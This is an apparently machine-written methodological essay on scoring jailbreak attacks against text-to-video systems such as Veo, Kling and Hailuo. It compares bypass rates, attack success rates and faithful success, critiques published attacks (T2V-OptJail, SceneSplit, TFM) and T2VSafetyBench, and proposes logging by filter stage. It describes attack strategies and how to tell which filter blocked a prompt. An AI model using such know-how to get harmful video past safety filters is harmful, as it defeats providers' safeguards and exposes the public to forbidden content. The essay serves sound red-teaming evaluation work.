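# Judging whether a text-to-video jailbreak succeeded: passing the filter versus producing the harmful content requested

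## Text-to-video systems, their filters and the possible outcomes of an attack

A text-to-video system produces a short video clip from a written description, called a prompt. Google (Veo), Kuaishou (Kling), MiniMax (Hailuo) and ByteDance (Seedance) offer such systems as commercial services, and anyone with suitable hardware can run open-source models such as Open-Sora. Providers forbid some content, such as pornography, gore and hateful material, and enforce these rules partly through automatic safety filters. A jailbreak is an attempt to obtain forbidden content despite the filters, usually by rewording the prompt so that it looks less harmful than the video the attacker wants.

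A jailbreak attempt starts with a request, the original harmful prompt, which the attacker rewords into an adversarial prompt and sends to the system. The filters can check only the adversarial prompt and the resulting clip, while the attacker wants what the request describes. A clip may pass every filter but be harmless, or it may be harmful but not show what was requested. Attack papers usually report a single number, the attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of requests for which the system releases a video and a judge (the model or person who labels the videos) labels it harmful. Interpreting the ASR correctly requires knowing where an attempt can fail.

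### From prompt to video

Veo generates video in a way typical of current systems. Google trains a network to remove noise from latent vectors, which are compressed numerical representations of video. To make a clip, the system starts from random noise and applies the network repeatedly until a video remains. The prompt steers this process. *T2V-OptJail* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) models the steering as cross-attention, which gives each word of the prompt a weight for each frame, and reports that in some frames a few words carry nearly all the weight. If an attacker replaces one of those words, the frames that depended on it may change while the rest of the clip stays mostly the same.

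Generation starts from random noise, so the same prompt can produce different clips. An adversarial prompt may therefore produce a harmful video on one run and a harmless one on the next, even if the filters have not changed.

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Two Frames Matter*, write the whole system as a formula:

Y = f_post( g( f_pre(X) ) )

The input filter f_pre checks the prompt X before the generator g makes a video. The output filter f_post checks the finished video before release, and Y is the video that reaches the user.

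Outsiders cannot inspect the filters of commercial systems. Open-Sora 1.1 comes without filters, so Liu and colleagues had to build two for it. Their input filter classifies the prompt with CLIP, a model that maps texts and images to vectors so that their similarity can be computed. Their output filter samples frames from the video and runs an image classifier on them to detect sexual and other unsafe material. Because this type of output filter checks still images, it may well miss harm that depends on the order of events.

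Not every system has both an input filter and an output filter. According to Chen and colleagues, PixVerse and Seedance check the prompt and the finished video, Hailuo and Kling check only the finished video, and the open-source models Wan, CogVideoX and HunyuanVideo check neither. These differences affect how to interpret a bypass rate, which is the share of adversarial prompts that the filters let through. If Hailuo really has no input filter, its input-filter bypass rate is 100% for any set of prompts, and only its output-filter rate is informative. The classification is open to some doubt. Liu and colleagues, who tested the older Kling 1.0, report that its safety filter blocked the original requests behind their two printed examples. But they treat all of a system's filters as a single black box, so their result doesn't show whether Kling 1.0 stopped the prompt or the video.

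The formula also leaves out the rewriting that some providers do before the prompt reaches the generator. Google Cloud's *Turn off Veo on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's prompt rewriter* describes a language model that adds visual description, camera motion, speech and sound effects to the user's prompt. This rewriter is on by default for Veo 2. Switching it off may lower video quality and change how closely the video matches the prompt.

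The rewriter makes an attack harder to score because it adds a third text between the request and the video, which can make the video more or less harmful. Liu and colleagues mention systems that revise an unsafe prompt so that the output is safe, in which case the attacker gets a video without the harmful content. Added detail could also make a vague adversarial prompt more explicit. The scorer often cannot check which happened, since Veo returns the rewritten text only when the original prompt has fewer than 30 words, and adversarial prompts can easily be longer.

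### Google's account of Veo's filters

Google Cloud's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines* explains how Veo users can tell whether a filter blocked their prompt or the generated video. An error message that the prompt could not be submitted or might violate policy means that the input triggered a filter. If the user receives fewer videos than requested, the system generated the missing ones and then blocked them.

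The second signal depends on how many clips the user requests. Veo 2 can generate one to four per submission. If a user requests four and only three arrive, the partial block is obvious. A user who requests one clip and gets none needs other evidence, which can come from Google Cloud's *GenerateVideoResponse*. It has fields for the number of filtered videos and the reasons they were filtered.

Veo may also attach a support code to a refusal. Google's table maps the codes to categories such as violence, sexual content, hate, dangerous content and third-party content, plus a general code for a video safety violation. Veo rejects photorealistic depictions of prominent people unless Google has put the project on an allowlist, and depictions of children depend on a setting as well as an allowlist. Two teams could send the same adversarial prompt to the same model and record different bypass rates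 because their accounts have different permissions or settings.

Google says less about its newer video model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026) mentions "advanced production filters" and a digital watermark, but doesn't describe where the filters sit or how a user would recognise a block. Google is also still updating the model line. Nangia's *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (2026) announced 15-second clips in November, roughly twice the maximum length for Veo 2. Longer clips contain more material that an output filter or a judge could miss.

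### Six outcomes of an attempt

An attempt can end in six ways. The table's right-hand columns show which of the usual measures count each outcome as a success.

| Outcome | What happens | Bypass rate (both filters) | ASR | Faithful success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked at the prompt | The input filter rejects the adversarial prompt and no video exists | No | No | No |
| Withheld after generation | The system makes a video and the output filter stops it | No | No | No |
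| Released but harmless | The user receives a video in which the judge finds no harm | Yes | No | No |
| Harmful but off-target | The video is harmful but does not show what the request asked for | Yes | Yes | No |
| On target but degraded | The video attempts the requested content but is too distorted, incoherent or vague to convey it | Yes | Depends on the judge | No |
| Faithful | The video is harmful and shows what the request asked for | Yes | Yes | Yes |

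Suppose a user requests a video of a well-known actor beating a stranger. If the released clip shows the two shaking hands, it is harmless. If it shows an unknown man beating the stranger, most judges would call the violence harmful, but the clip is off-target because the actor is missing. If the actor appears but the two bodies blend together so much that no viewer could tell whether he is hitting or hugging the stranger, the clip is degraded.

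Off-target results occur in practice. Lee, Park and colleagues (2025) concede in *Jailbreaking on Text-to-Video Models via Scene Splitting Strategy* that their attack, SceneSplit, works poorly when the identity of a person or character matters. Rewording dilutes the identifying features, and the system often generates a different individual who only vaguely resembles the one requested. A video can also be harmful without matching the request when there is no attacker. Google's *Veo 3 Tech Report* gives the example of a user who innocently asks for a video of a civil conflict and receives extreme gore. A judge who looks only for harm would give that clip the same mark as a successful attack.

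Degraded video is harder to classify because quality comes in degrees. Google DeepMind lists scenes with complex motion among the known weaknesses of Gemini Omni Flash, so some degradation will come from the generator rather than the filters or the rewording. Duration also matters, as Liu and colleagues point out that a small proportion of unsafe frames has little impact because they pass so quickly during playback. Before looking at results, a scorer has to decide whether a half-second flash of the requested content makes a clip faithful or leaves it too vague to count.

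If the judge rates a degraded clip as harmful, the clip raises the ASR without being a faithful success, just as a harmful off-target clip does. Otherwise, it belongs with the harmless videos in any count based on harm.

### Two attacks on the same 200 requests

An invented example shows how much the measures can differ. Attacks A and B each get one attempt at each of the same 200 requests. The percentages are shares of all 200.

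| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked at the prompt | 60 | 100 |
| Withheld after generation | 20 | 10 |
| Released | 120 (60%) | 90 (45%) |
| Released and harmful | 70 (35%) | 66 (33%) |
| Released, harmful and faithful | 42 (21%) | 60 (30%) |

A leads on release, the bypass rate for both filters together, by 60% to 45%. It also leads on harm, the usual ASR, but only by 35% to 33%, a margin of four videos. B leads on faithful success by 30% to 21%, because more of A's released videos fall short of the request. Of A's 120 released videos, 50 are harmless and 28 are harmful but off-target or degraded. Of B's 90, 24 are harmless and only 6 are harmful but not faithful.

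Both rankings are reasonable. A provider worried about harmful video reaching users has reason to care about all 70 of A's harmful clips, including the 28 that don't match what the attacker requested. But a claim that A gives an attacker better control over forbidden content would be false on these numbers, and a reader could not tell that from the ASR alone.

The stages can be separated by writing faithful success as a product. Let I stand for passing the input filter, O for passing the output filter, H for a video that the judge labels harmful, and F for a video that is faithful to the request. Then

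P(faithful success) = P(I) × P(O | I) × P(H | I, O) × P(F | I, O, H)

The vertical bar means "given". P(O | I), for instance, is the probability of passing the output filter among attempts that have already passed the input filter. With the counts above:

| Factor | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the input filter | 140/200 = 0.70 | 100/200 = 0.50 |
| Passes the output filter, given that | 120/140 = 0.86 | 90/100 = 0.90 |
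| Harmful, given release | 70/120 = 0.58 | 66/90 = 0.73 |
| Faithful, given release and harm | 42/70 = 0.60 | 60/66 = 0.91 |
| Product | 0.21 | 0.30 |

A is ahead at the input filter but behind everywhere else. Multiplying the first two factors gives the rate of bypassing both filters, and multiplying the first three gives the ASR. The ASR does not include the fourth factor.

The equation holds exactly even if the stages are dependent, which they usually will be, since the rewording that helps a prompt past the input filter may also change what the video shows. Multiplying A's first factor by B's other three, which gives 42%, is therefore not a sound way to predict the faithful success rate of a combined attack. B's 0.91 covers only the 66 harmful clips that B's own prompts produced, not what the prompts rejected by the filter would have produced.

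Chen and colleagues also write attack success as a product, but of only two probabilities: that the prompt passes the input filter and that the video passes the output filter. Their formula has no term for harmful content. Applied to the example, it would give 60% for A and 45% for B, which are the rates at which videos are released. Their experiments use a stricter definition, counting a success only if the judge also finds unsafe content in the video.

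### Three attack studies

Three studies supply much of the evidence on how the choice of measure affects claims about attacks. In all three, researchers use a language model to help reword requests from T2VSafetyBench, a 2024 benchmark of malicious prompts for text-to-video systems, and use OpenAI's GPT-4o as an automatic judge. Chen and colleagues call their attack TFM.

| Study | Systems tested | Requests | Attempts allowed per request | Headline ASR |
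|---|---|---|---|---|
| T2V-OptJail, Liu and colleagues | Pika 1.5, Luma 1.0, Kling 1.0, Open-Sora 1.1 | 700 (50 in each of 14 categories) | Search of up to 20 rounds, with 5 variants | Pika 55.9%, Luma 43.0%, Kling 37.9%, Open-Sora 67.1% |
| SceneSplit, Lee and colleagues | Luma Ray2, Hailuo, Veo 2, Kling 1.0, Sora 2 | 220 (20 in each of 11 categories) | Up to 15 | Luma 77.2%, Hailuo 84.1%, Veo 78.2%, Kling 78.6%, Sora 68.6% |
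| TFM, Chen and colleagues | PixVerse V5, Hailuo 02, Kling 2.1 Master, Seedance 1.0 Pro | 700 (50 in each of 14 categories) | Not stated | PixVerse 52%, Hailuo 60%, Kling 49%, Seedance 45% |

The column on attempts covers quite different procedures. Lee and colleagues stop as soon as one of the 15 attempts yields a video that the judge scores as unsafe, and they count a blocked attempt as a failure. T2V-OptJail uses the system's responses to guide a search for the best adversarial prompt. Each round scores a candidate and its five variants, partly by the videos they produce, so a full-length search could use up to 120 generations for one request. Chen and colleagues allow the attacker "a limited number of queries" and give no figure.

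The 67.1% for Open-Sora measures the attack against filters that Liu and colleagues added themselves, so it is not evidence about a commercial provider's defences. Chen and colleagues say they evaluate seven models but report attack results only for the four commercial ones. According to a note now in OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card*, the Sora product has been unavailable since 26 April 2026, so the 68.6% for Sora 2 describes a service that the public can no longer use.

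SceneSplit's eleven categories do not include public figures or copyright, which the other two studies both cover. Lee and colleagues say their attack tends to lose the identity of its target in these two areas. SceneSplit's average therefore comes from categories where this kind of off-target video is less likely.

None of the three requires a video to match the request to count as a success. Liu and colleagues, like Lee and colleagues, report this match separately, using a similarity score that measures how close the request and a caption of the video are in a model's representation. Each headline ASR therefore includes only the first three factors of the product above, so a harmful clip of the wrong person counts as a full success.

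## Deciding what counts as success and fixing the original request

Before generating any video, anyone scoring an attack has to decide which outcomes count as success and what exactly the attacker wanted. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) write the success criterion for a jailbreak as a function of the system's response and the base prompt, which corresponds to the request. They keep this criterion separate from the judge, who only approximates it. They also point out that a criterion can be precise but useless, and give the example of a rule that classes a response as undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus".

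### Which measure answers which question

The owner of a filter needs the input-filter bypass rate, which measures the prompt check, and the release rate, which measures both filters together. A high release rate doesn't prove that the filters failed, since an output filter is right to release a harmless clip. In *T2VSafetyBench*, Miao, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested nine models and found that Pika did not refuse requests for copyrighted or trademarked material but produced videos without the infringing marks, probably because of how its developers trained it. Human assessors found infringement in only 9.5% of cases, the second-lowest rate of the nine. Pika's release rate alone would suggest that it had no defence on copyright, even though its low harm rate suggests a strong one.

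Someone assessing harm to the public needs the ASR, because it counts harmful videos whether or not they match the request. It measures how much harm the system produces now, not how well the provider has protected it. All nine models had fairly low rates for discriminatory content, between 2.6% and 30% as judged by GPT-4o, which Miao and colleagues attribute mainly to the models' limited ability to depict such an abstract concept. A better generator with the same filters could easily produce more discriminatory videos.

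The ASR also gives every harmful video the same weight, so twenty clips of sexual innuendo count as much as twenty clips of extreme gore. *InGuard* (2026) makes a similar point about safety benchmarks for image generators, which record the risks a prompt carries and how often it elicits them, but not how severe each risk is.

A claim that an attacker controls the output requires faithful success. Liu and colleagues make such a claim for T2V-OptJail, crediting it with advantages in "content control" as well as attack effectiveness. They also acknowledge that getting past a text filter does not guarantee an effective attack. Their ASR does not measure whether the output matches the request, so only their similarity score could support the claim about control.

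Other work on video safety already measures harm and usefulness separately. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SafeSora*, had people compare generated videos and judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. *SafeGen-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that take a starting image as well as a text prompt, measures both the safety of each video and its consistency with the prompt.

### Whether harmful off-target videos count

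In the typical disputed case, the clip shows an unknown man, instead of the requested actor, beating a stranger. One argument for counting it as a success is that the provider's rules forbid violent footage regardless of who wanted it, and the system released such footage in response to a prompt built to get around those rules. People who come across the clip later see the same beating whether or not the person who wrote the prompt is pleased with it. Excluding such clips would also make an unsafe generator look safe. If a system turned every request for a specific assault into some other assault, its success rate would be zero when counting only clips that match the request, but it would still have a serious safety problem.

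The case against counting off-target harm as success is that the attacker did not get what they wanted. A person who wants to discredit an actor has no use for a clip of somebody else. It is also less clear that the attack caused the harm. Generators sometimes produce harmful clips from innocent prompts, as Google reports for Veo 3, and an off-target clip may be one of these accidents. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *T2I-RiskyPrompt* that existing sets of risky prompts, including T2VSafetyBench, produce risky images mainly because the wording is ambiguous and the models are random. Before crediting an attack with off-target harm, a scorer would want to know how often comparable innocent prompts lead to harmful clips on the same system.

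Whether off-target harm counts as success depends on the claim. It counts, even when accidental, if the claim is that a service can release violent video, but not if the claim is that a method gives attackers the video they want. Chouldechova and colleagues likewise distinguish the safety of a system from the efficacy of an attack method, and argue that comparisons of attack success rates (ASRs) often provide poor evidence for either.

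Whether an off-target video counts as a success also depends on the attacker's aim. Any gore may satisfy someone who wants shocking footage to post online, but faking evidence against a particular person requires a video that closely matches the request. An off-target video can also be more harmful than the requested one, for instance if the request describes an invented politician and the generator produces a recognisable real one. Counting harmful off-target videos separately lets readers include or exclude them depending on the claim they want to check.

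### What T2VSafetyBench contains

In all three attack studies, what "the original request" means depends on the contents of T2VSafetyBench, which exists in at least two versions under the same title.

| | 12-category version | 14-category version |
|---|---|---|
| Total prompts | 4,400 | 5,151 |
| Prompts from existing collections | 2,325 from VidProM | 1,787 from VidProM, 665 based on UnsafeBench, 302 from Gate2AI, 87 from I2P |
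| Written by GPT-4 | 1,230 | 1,558 |
| Produced by jailbreak attacks | 845 (19%) | 752 (15%) |
| Harm that depends on the order of events | One category | Three categories |
| Videos in the main experiment | Four for each prompt | One for each prompt in a subset of 689 |

VidProM is a collection of 1.67 million prompts that real users wrote for video generators. Miao and colleagues ran a text classifier over it, selected prompts with an estimated probability above 0.8 of being unsafe, and reviewed them by hand. For the 14-category version, they added prompts from I2P, a set of hand-written prompts on inappropriate themes, and from Gate2AI, a website where people share prompts. UnsafeBench consists of images, so they wrote prompts to match 665 of them. They describe all four collections as real-world data, although these 665 prompts did not come from users.

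For the remaining unaltered prompts, the team asked GPT-4 for test cases of varying length and complexity, then removed those too similar to existing ones.

Eleven categories appear in both versions: pornography, borderline pornography, violence, gore, disturbing content, public figures, discrimination, political sensitivity, copyright and trademark infringement, illegal activities, and misinformation. The 12-category version adds temporal risk, where each frame looks harmless but the sequence is harmful. The 14-category version splits temporal risk into sequential actions, dynamic variation (one thing turning into another), and coherent context (such as subtitles that become offensive when read in order).

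The choice of version can change the results drastically. Miao and colleagues tested Open-Sora 1.1 on both. They report that human assessors found harm in 3.2% of its temporal-risk videos with the 12-category version. With the 14-category version, the human figures were 67.3% for sequential actions, 94.3% for dynamic variation and 36.1% for coherent context. The automatic scores also rose, from 3.7% to between 55.6% and 74.3%. The most likely reason is the different prompts. The automatic judge also changed, from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, but that cannot explain the rise in the human ratings.

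A later paper's summary of the benchmark may not show which version its requests came from. Liu and colleagues cite 14 categories and 5,151 prompts, which matches the categories they test. Lee and colleagues cite 12 categories and 4,400 prompts, yet they report separate results for sequential action and dynamic variation, which are separate categories only in the 14-category version. They may have divided the temporal-risk prompts themselves, since the 12-category paper mentions both as types of temporal risk. To be sure, a reader has to check the category list in the attack paper and, where the researchers have released them, the requests.

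### Requests that someone has already altered

Miao and colleagues included prompts produced by jailbreak attacks because they wanted prompts that were more likely to yield unsafe videos. That is reasonable for a general test of a model's safety, but it causes a problem when researchers use the same prompts to test a new attack. The new attack then rewords a prompt that an earlier attack has already reworded. The study treats this adversarial prompt as the original request, and the plain description behind it may not be in the data.

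This makes fidelity hard to define. Two of the attack methods behind the altered prompts insert a lot of gibberish, and nobody can say what a video faithful to gibberish would show. A low similarity score against such a prompt may only mean that the prompt was unreadable, so it would be weak evidence about whether the video shows what the first attacker wanted.

Altered prompts also affect the other measures. A prompt designed to avoid a filter may pass the input filter even without the new attack. The generator may also misinterpret it. Miao and colleagues found these prompts less effective on Open-Sora, which could not parse the gibberish and so failed to produce the intended videos. A study that uses the benchmark's prompts unchanged as its baseline could underestimate the harm that plain requests would have caused.

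If altered prompts were spread evenly across categories, a random sample of 700 from the 14-category version would contain about 100 of them. Liu and colleagues drew 700 at random and do not mention cleaning the prompts. Lee and colleagues drew 220 at random, which on the same assumption would include 32 to 42 altered prompts, depending on the version.

Chen and colleagues considered the mixture unsuitable for comparing attacks, so they built a cleaned set for TFM. They kept only unique prompts in natural language, then randomly drew 700 requests from these, 50 per category. Liu and colleagues' set for T2V-OptJail has the same size and balance, but the two teams sampled separately from different pools, so the two attacks were not necessarily tested on the same requests.

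The natural-language rule removes gibberish but may let some altered prompts through. One of the attack methods in T2VSafetyBench uses a language model to write its prompts, and these can be fluent. Removing them reliably would require knowing the source of each prompt, and Chen and colleagues don't mention using that information. Their rule also doesn't remove requests that are natural but vague.

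Zhang and colleagues tried to measure how clear existing requests are using perplexity, which is high when a language model predicts a text poorly. They obtained 3,143 for the 12-category version of T2VSafetyBench and 86 for their own prompts. These figures probably exaggerate the difference in clarity, because gibberish raises perplexity sharply and they had GPT-4o polish their own prompts, which tends to make text more predictable. Perplexity also fails to detect vagueness, since "a man does something bad" is easy to predict but describes almost nothing.

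When they gave the prompts to image generators, 52.5% of the images from T2VSafetyBench prompts were risky, compared with 74.1% for their own set. Video generators may behave differently, but this suggests that some requests often fail to produce harm even before a new attack rewords them. An attack study would count such a failure against the attack. To screen out such requests, the image benchmark Six-CD keeps a prompt only if at least four out of five generations are unsafe, according to *InGuard*.

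### How the level of detail changes the verdict

Even with a clean request, the result depends on how much of it the scorer treats as the target. Suppose a request describes a named footballer spray-painting a statue, and an attack produces four clips. The table shows whether each clip counts as a success when the target is a category, a specific act, or that act by the named person.

| What the clip shows | Illegal activity | Someone spray-paints a statue | The named footballer spray-paints a statue |
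|---|---|---|---|
| An unknown man breaks a shop window | Yes | No | No |
| The footballer breaks a shop window | Yes | No | No |
| An unknown man spray-paints a statue | Yes | Yes | No |
| The footballer spray-paints a statue | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Success rate | 100% | 50% | 25% |

T2VSafetyBench sets the broadest target, scoring a video against the definition of its category. But the definitions vary in how much of the request they cover. Violence includes any physical aggression, regardless of who attacks whom. The public figures category requires a person's likeness, so an unrecognisable face does not count as harmful. Human assessors gave the open-source model Open-Sora-Plan a rate of only 27.3% in this category, which Miao and colleagues attribute mainly to the large proportion of unrecognisable figures. A harm score for public figures therefore tests whether the video matches part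 of the request, so the gap between ASR and faithful success should be smaller than for violence.

The results for TFM are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. Across the four commercial systems, its ASR ranges from 64% to 84% for violence and from 22% to 44% for public figures. Providers may filter famous names more strictly. Some of the difference could also arise because it is harder to generate the right person from a reworded prompt.

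Sometimes a single detail makes a video harmful. One of the benchmark's misinformation examples describes another massive fire at Notre-Dame in Paris. A clip of an unnamed church on fire would keep most of the scene but would not mislead anyone about Notre-Dame.

The success criterion should be as detailed as the request. If the request names a footballer, the clip has to show him, but if it says "someone", any person will do. Vague requests are easier to satisfy, so an attack tested on them will look more faithful than the same attack tested on detailed requests. A study can show how detailed its requests are by reporting how many required elements they contain.

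### Breaking a request into required elements

A scorer can apply the same target to every clip by turning the request into a short list of what the video must show: who is involved, what they do, what results and in what order things happen. Suppose the full request is for a video of the footballer spraying red paint on the statue of a rival club's founder until its face is covered, and then a guard running towards him.

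| Element | What the video must show | Near miss that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Who | The footballer, recognisable as himself | An unknown man in the same team's shirt |
| Act | He sprays paint on the statue | He stands next to a statue that already has paint on it |
| Result | Paint covers the statue's face | He sprays, but the face stays clean |
| Order | The guard starts running after the spraying | The guard is already chasing him when the clip begins |

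The scorer should begin with the plain request. If only an altered version exists and nobody can recover the original wording, dropping the item is better than guessing. The scorer should then list every element the request states, without adding details that merely seem likely. Here the list would include the guard but not a crowd of onlookers.

Then the scorer decides which elements are required. One way is to ask whether the attacker would still have the video they wanted if a detail changed. The exact shade of red is probably incidental, but the statue's identity may matter if the purpose is to provoke the rival club's supporters, in which case it needs its own row. The scorer should also mark the elements that make the video harmful, here the footballer's likeness and the vandalism. A clip that lacks either of these may be harmless as well as off-target, while one that lacks only the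 guard is still harmful.

Ideally, two people make the list independently and settle their differences before either sees an adversarial prompt or a video. Reading the adversarial prompt first may lead them to treat its vaguer wording as the target, and watching the clips first may lead them to decide that whatever is missing was never important. Once scoring begins, the list should stay the same for every attack being compared.

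The nearest precedent is T2I-RiskyPrompt, which deals with image generation. For each prompt, Zhang and colleagues recorded the visual elements that made the generated images risky. They then gave a vision-language model a description of those elements and asked it whether new images contained them. Even a model with only three billion parameters classified images with 91.8% accuracy. But they wrote their lists after seeing the images and included only elements that contributed to the risk. A list for judging fidelity has to come from the request and include required elements that are harmless in themselves, such as the guard. The order of events also matters in video, and a single image cannot show it.

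The generator may be unable to produce some elements of the request. Chen and colleagues limited their clips to five seconds, which leaves little time for the spraying, the covered face and the guard's arrival. One way to check is to send the system a harmless request with the same structure, such as a gardener watering a plant until its pot overflows, after which a colleague runs over. If the system cannot produce that sequence either, the guard's absence is little evidence of whether the attack worked.

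The list must also cover anything the attacker supplies besides text. *SafeGen-Bench* pairs each of its 392 prompts with a starting frame, which could show a person's face or a location that isn't in the prompt. The request then includes both the prompt and the image, and the scorer has to take the required elements from both.

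## Recording what the filters let through

Testers should first send the request without rewording it. If the system blocks it, the attack has a filter to get past. If the system releases a harmful video, the request needed no rewording, so a later success with an adversarial prompt is not evidence of a bypass.

Liu and colleagues define the attack as starting from a request that the system's filter blocks, but many of their requests did not fit this definition. When they sent the benchmark's prompts unchanged, GPT-4o judged the resulting videos harmful for 29.3% of prompts on Kling, 32.9% on Luma, 47.7% on Pika and 55.7% on Open-Sora. Their attack, T2V-OptJail, raised the Open-Sora figure to 67.1%. If every prompt that succeeded unchanged also succeeded after rewording, then about 80 of the 700 prompts succeeded only because of the attack. The number may be higher, since rewording could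 have made some working prompts fail, but Liu and colleagues report only the totals.

Deng and Chen (2023), in *Harnessing LLM to Attack LLM-Guarded Text-to-Image Models*, ran this control. They wrote 100 sensitive prompts for image generators and confirmed that DALL·E 3 and Midjourney, the systems they planned to attack, consistently rejected all of them. They also note that a filter built on a language model may judge the same prompt differently at different times, so a single rejection is weak evidence. Sending each plain request several times, interleaved with the attack attempts, is safer. Chen and colleagues warn that providers may update their safety pipelines without notice, and an update between separate batches of plain requests and attacks would look like an effect of the attack.

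### Logging each attempt by stage

For every submission, the log should contain the exact text, the date, the model version, the account settings, the system's full response and the stage at which the attempt stopped. For the request about the footballer and the statue, it might look like this:

| Submission | Response | Entry in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | Error message: the prompt violates policy | Blocked at the prompt |
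| Adversarial prompt 1 | No clip, and the response counts one filtered video | Withheld after generation |
| Adversarial prompt 2 | No clip, only a general error message | Stopped, stage unknown |
| Adversarial prompt 3 | One clip | Released, still to be judged |

Adversarial prompt 2 may have triggered a filter, but a server fault would look the same. Sending it again together with an obviously harmless prompt helps tell the two apart. If the harmless prompt also fails, the service is probably at fault, and the attempt should not count.

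When it remains unknown at which stage the system stopped some attempts, the scorer can give a range. Suppose that of 200 attempts, the system blocks 60 at the prompt, withholds 20 after generation, releases 90 and stops 30 at an unknown stage. The bypass rate for both filters together is 45% wherever those 30 stopped. The bypass rate for the input filter alone is 55% if all 30 stopped at the prompt, and 70% if none did.

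Lee and colleagues must have had most of this information. SceneSplit handles blocked attempts and harmless videos differently, so their software had to distinguish the two every time. Their results count both as failures, so a reader can't tell which was more common. Keeping blocked attempts separate also prevents confusion in later scores, since some studies assign a similarity score to a video that never existed. Liu and colleagues, for example, treat a blocked prompt as an all-black video.

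### What an outsider cannot see

Veo's error messages and counts of filtered videos make it fairly easy to tell which of its two filters blocked a request. If a service returns only a general refusal, the response time may help. A refusal within a second almost certainly came before generation, but a slow one is only weak evidence that it came afterward, because the prompt may have waited in a queue.

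Silent rewriting by the provider is harder to detect because the log records only that the clip was released. If the rewriter made every harmful prompt safe, the bypass rate would be 100% and the ASR zero. A generator that can't depict the requested act would produce the same record, so scorers can't determine the cause from a "released but harmless" result alone. If the provider returns the rewritten prompt, the scorer should save it with the clip.

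### The bypass rate in text-to-image research

Researchers used the bypass rate for attacks on image generators before applying it to video, and papers have defined it differently. *SneakyPrompt* (Yang, Hui and colleagues, 2023) calls a prompt adversarial only if it passes the filter and produces an image with content similar to what a blocked prompt would have produced. Its bypass rate counts prompts that pass while keeping the forbidden meaning, so it already includes a check on content.

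Deng and Chen also used the term "bypass rate" but dropped that condition. For their attack, DACA, it is the share of adversarial prompts that get past the prompt check.

| | What counts as a bypass | Divided by | Also reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | The prompt passes and keeps the forbidden meaning | All queries sent to the system | FID, a measure of image quality |
| Deng and Chen | The prompt passes | Adversarial prompts tested | CLIP similarity between the image and the original prompt |

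The bypass rate also depends on whether it is calculated per query or per request. If an attack uses a total of 300 queries and finds a working prompt for 60 of 100 requests, its bypass rate is 20% per query but 60% per request.

Neither of the additional measures replaces a judge. FID compares the statistics of two sets of images, so it can't show whether a particular image is harmful or matches its request. Deng and Chen did compare each image with the original prompt, using 100 harmless prompts and their images as a reference. But they kept this similarity separate from the bypass rate, so a prompt could count towards the bypass rate whatever its image showed. Their abstract still describes the bypass rates as success rates for generating "the intended images".

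Their headline figures also come from two different tests. In the one-time test, which uses each new adversarial prompt once, the best average was 76.6% on DALL·E 3. The re-use test gave up to 98%, but for that test they chose 180 prompts that had already produced good images and sent each one ten more times. The 98% therefore measures how reliably a prompt that has already worked passes again, and doesn't show that re-use makes an attack stronger. A later version of *SneakyPrompt* (2023) describes the opposite pattern for older text-based attacks, whose bypass rate may be high at first but falls on re-use. The one-time rate of 64% on Midjourney is less certain than it looks because it comes from only 25 adversarial prompts.

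Both kinds of measure appear in more recent image studies. *Reason2Attack* (2025) counts a success only if the prompt passes a text filter, the images pass an image filter, and an evaluator classifies the images as unsafe. *Jailbreaking Safeguarded Text-to-Image Models via Large Language Models* (2025) still reports a bypass rate and FID.

DACA's results on video show that a bypass rate may predict little. Liu and colleagues measured an ASR for DACA of 7.3% on Kling and 22.3% on Open-Sora, far below the rates for the benchmark's unmodified prompts. These results don't contradict the image study's figures, because the systems and requests differ, but they do mean that 76.6% shouldn't be read as the chance of obtaining harmful content.

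### Testing TFM's formula

Chen and colleagues explain TFM's success with a formula that multiplies the chance of passing the input filter by the chance of passing the output filter. The formula leaves out harm. On a system without filters, both factors equal 1, so any prompt scores 100%, even a harmless one. On a system with an output filter, an attack could score higher by producing less harmful videos, since those pass more easily.

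The formula also assumes that the two filters act independently. Suppose half of an attack's prompts are explicit and half are vague. The input filter passes 20% of the explicit prompts and 80% of the vague ones. If the system made a video for every prompt, the output filter would pass 40% of the explicit videos and 90% of the vague ones. The average pass rates are 50% and 65%, and their product is 32.5%. The actual release rate is higher, at 40%, because most of the prompts that pass the input filter are vague. Chen and colleagues call their factors "conditional", so they may have meant the second one to cover only prompts that had passed the first filter. That pass rate is 80% in this example, and 50% times 80% gives the correct 40%.

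The missing harm term appears a few lines later in their analysis, where they estimate the probability that the generator produces unsafe content. They never multiply it in. With U for an unsafe video, and I and O again for passing the input and output filters, the full formula would be

P(success) = P(I) × P(U | I) × P(O | I, U)

The last factor is the share of unsafe videos that the output filter misses. This figure would be useful to a provider, but an outsider cannot calculate it without seeing the withheld videos. An outsider has to judge harm after release, as Chen and colleagues do in their experiments, so the flaw in the formula does not affect their measured ASR.

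### A higher ASR without any filter

The formula would give 100% for every prompt on LTX-Video, an open-source model without a safety filter. Lee and colleagues measured an ASR of 41.3% on this model for the benchmark's prompts and 82.3% for SceneSplit. With no filter to bypass, the 41-point rise must have come entirely from other causes. SceneSplit's prompts may describe events in a way the generator can depict more easily, and the attack can make up to 15 attempts per request.

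On the five commercial systems, SceneSplit's gain over the benchmark's prompts was between 38 and 45 points, about the same as its gain without a filter. The size of the gain is therefore poor evidence of bypass. SceneSplit may still have evaded the commercial systems' filters, which may have stopped many prompts before one got through.

The results for pornography also show, even more clearly, that unaltered prompts can have a low ASR without any filtering. The benchmark's prompts succeeded in only 15% of cases (three requests out of 20) on LTX-Video, which has no filter, and in 0% to 10% of cases on the commercial systems. Filters may therefore not be the reason for the low rates on the commercial systems, although LTX-Video may have been trained on different data.

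Chen and colleagues could have run a similar check by reporting TFM's results on the three unfiltered models in their study.

### The unexplained drop on Hailuo

TFM includes a step that softens explicit wording, which Chen and colleagues say helps prompts pass the input filter. But removing the step cut TFM's ASR from 60% to 24% on Hailuo, which they list as having no input filter. On PixVerse, which they list as having both filters, the drop was smaller, from 52% to 27%.

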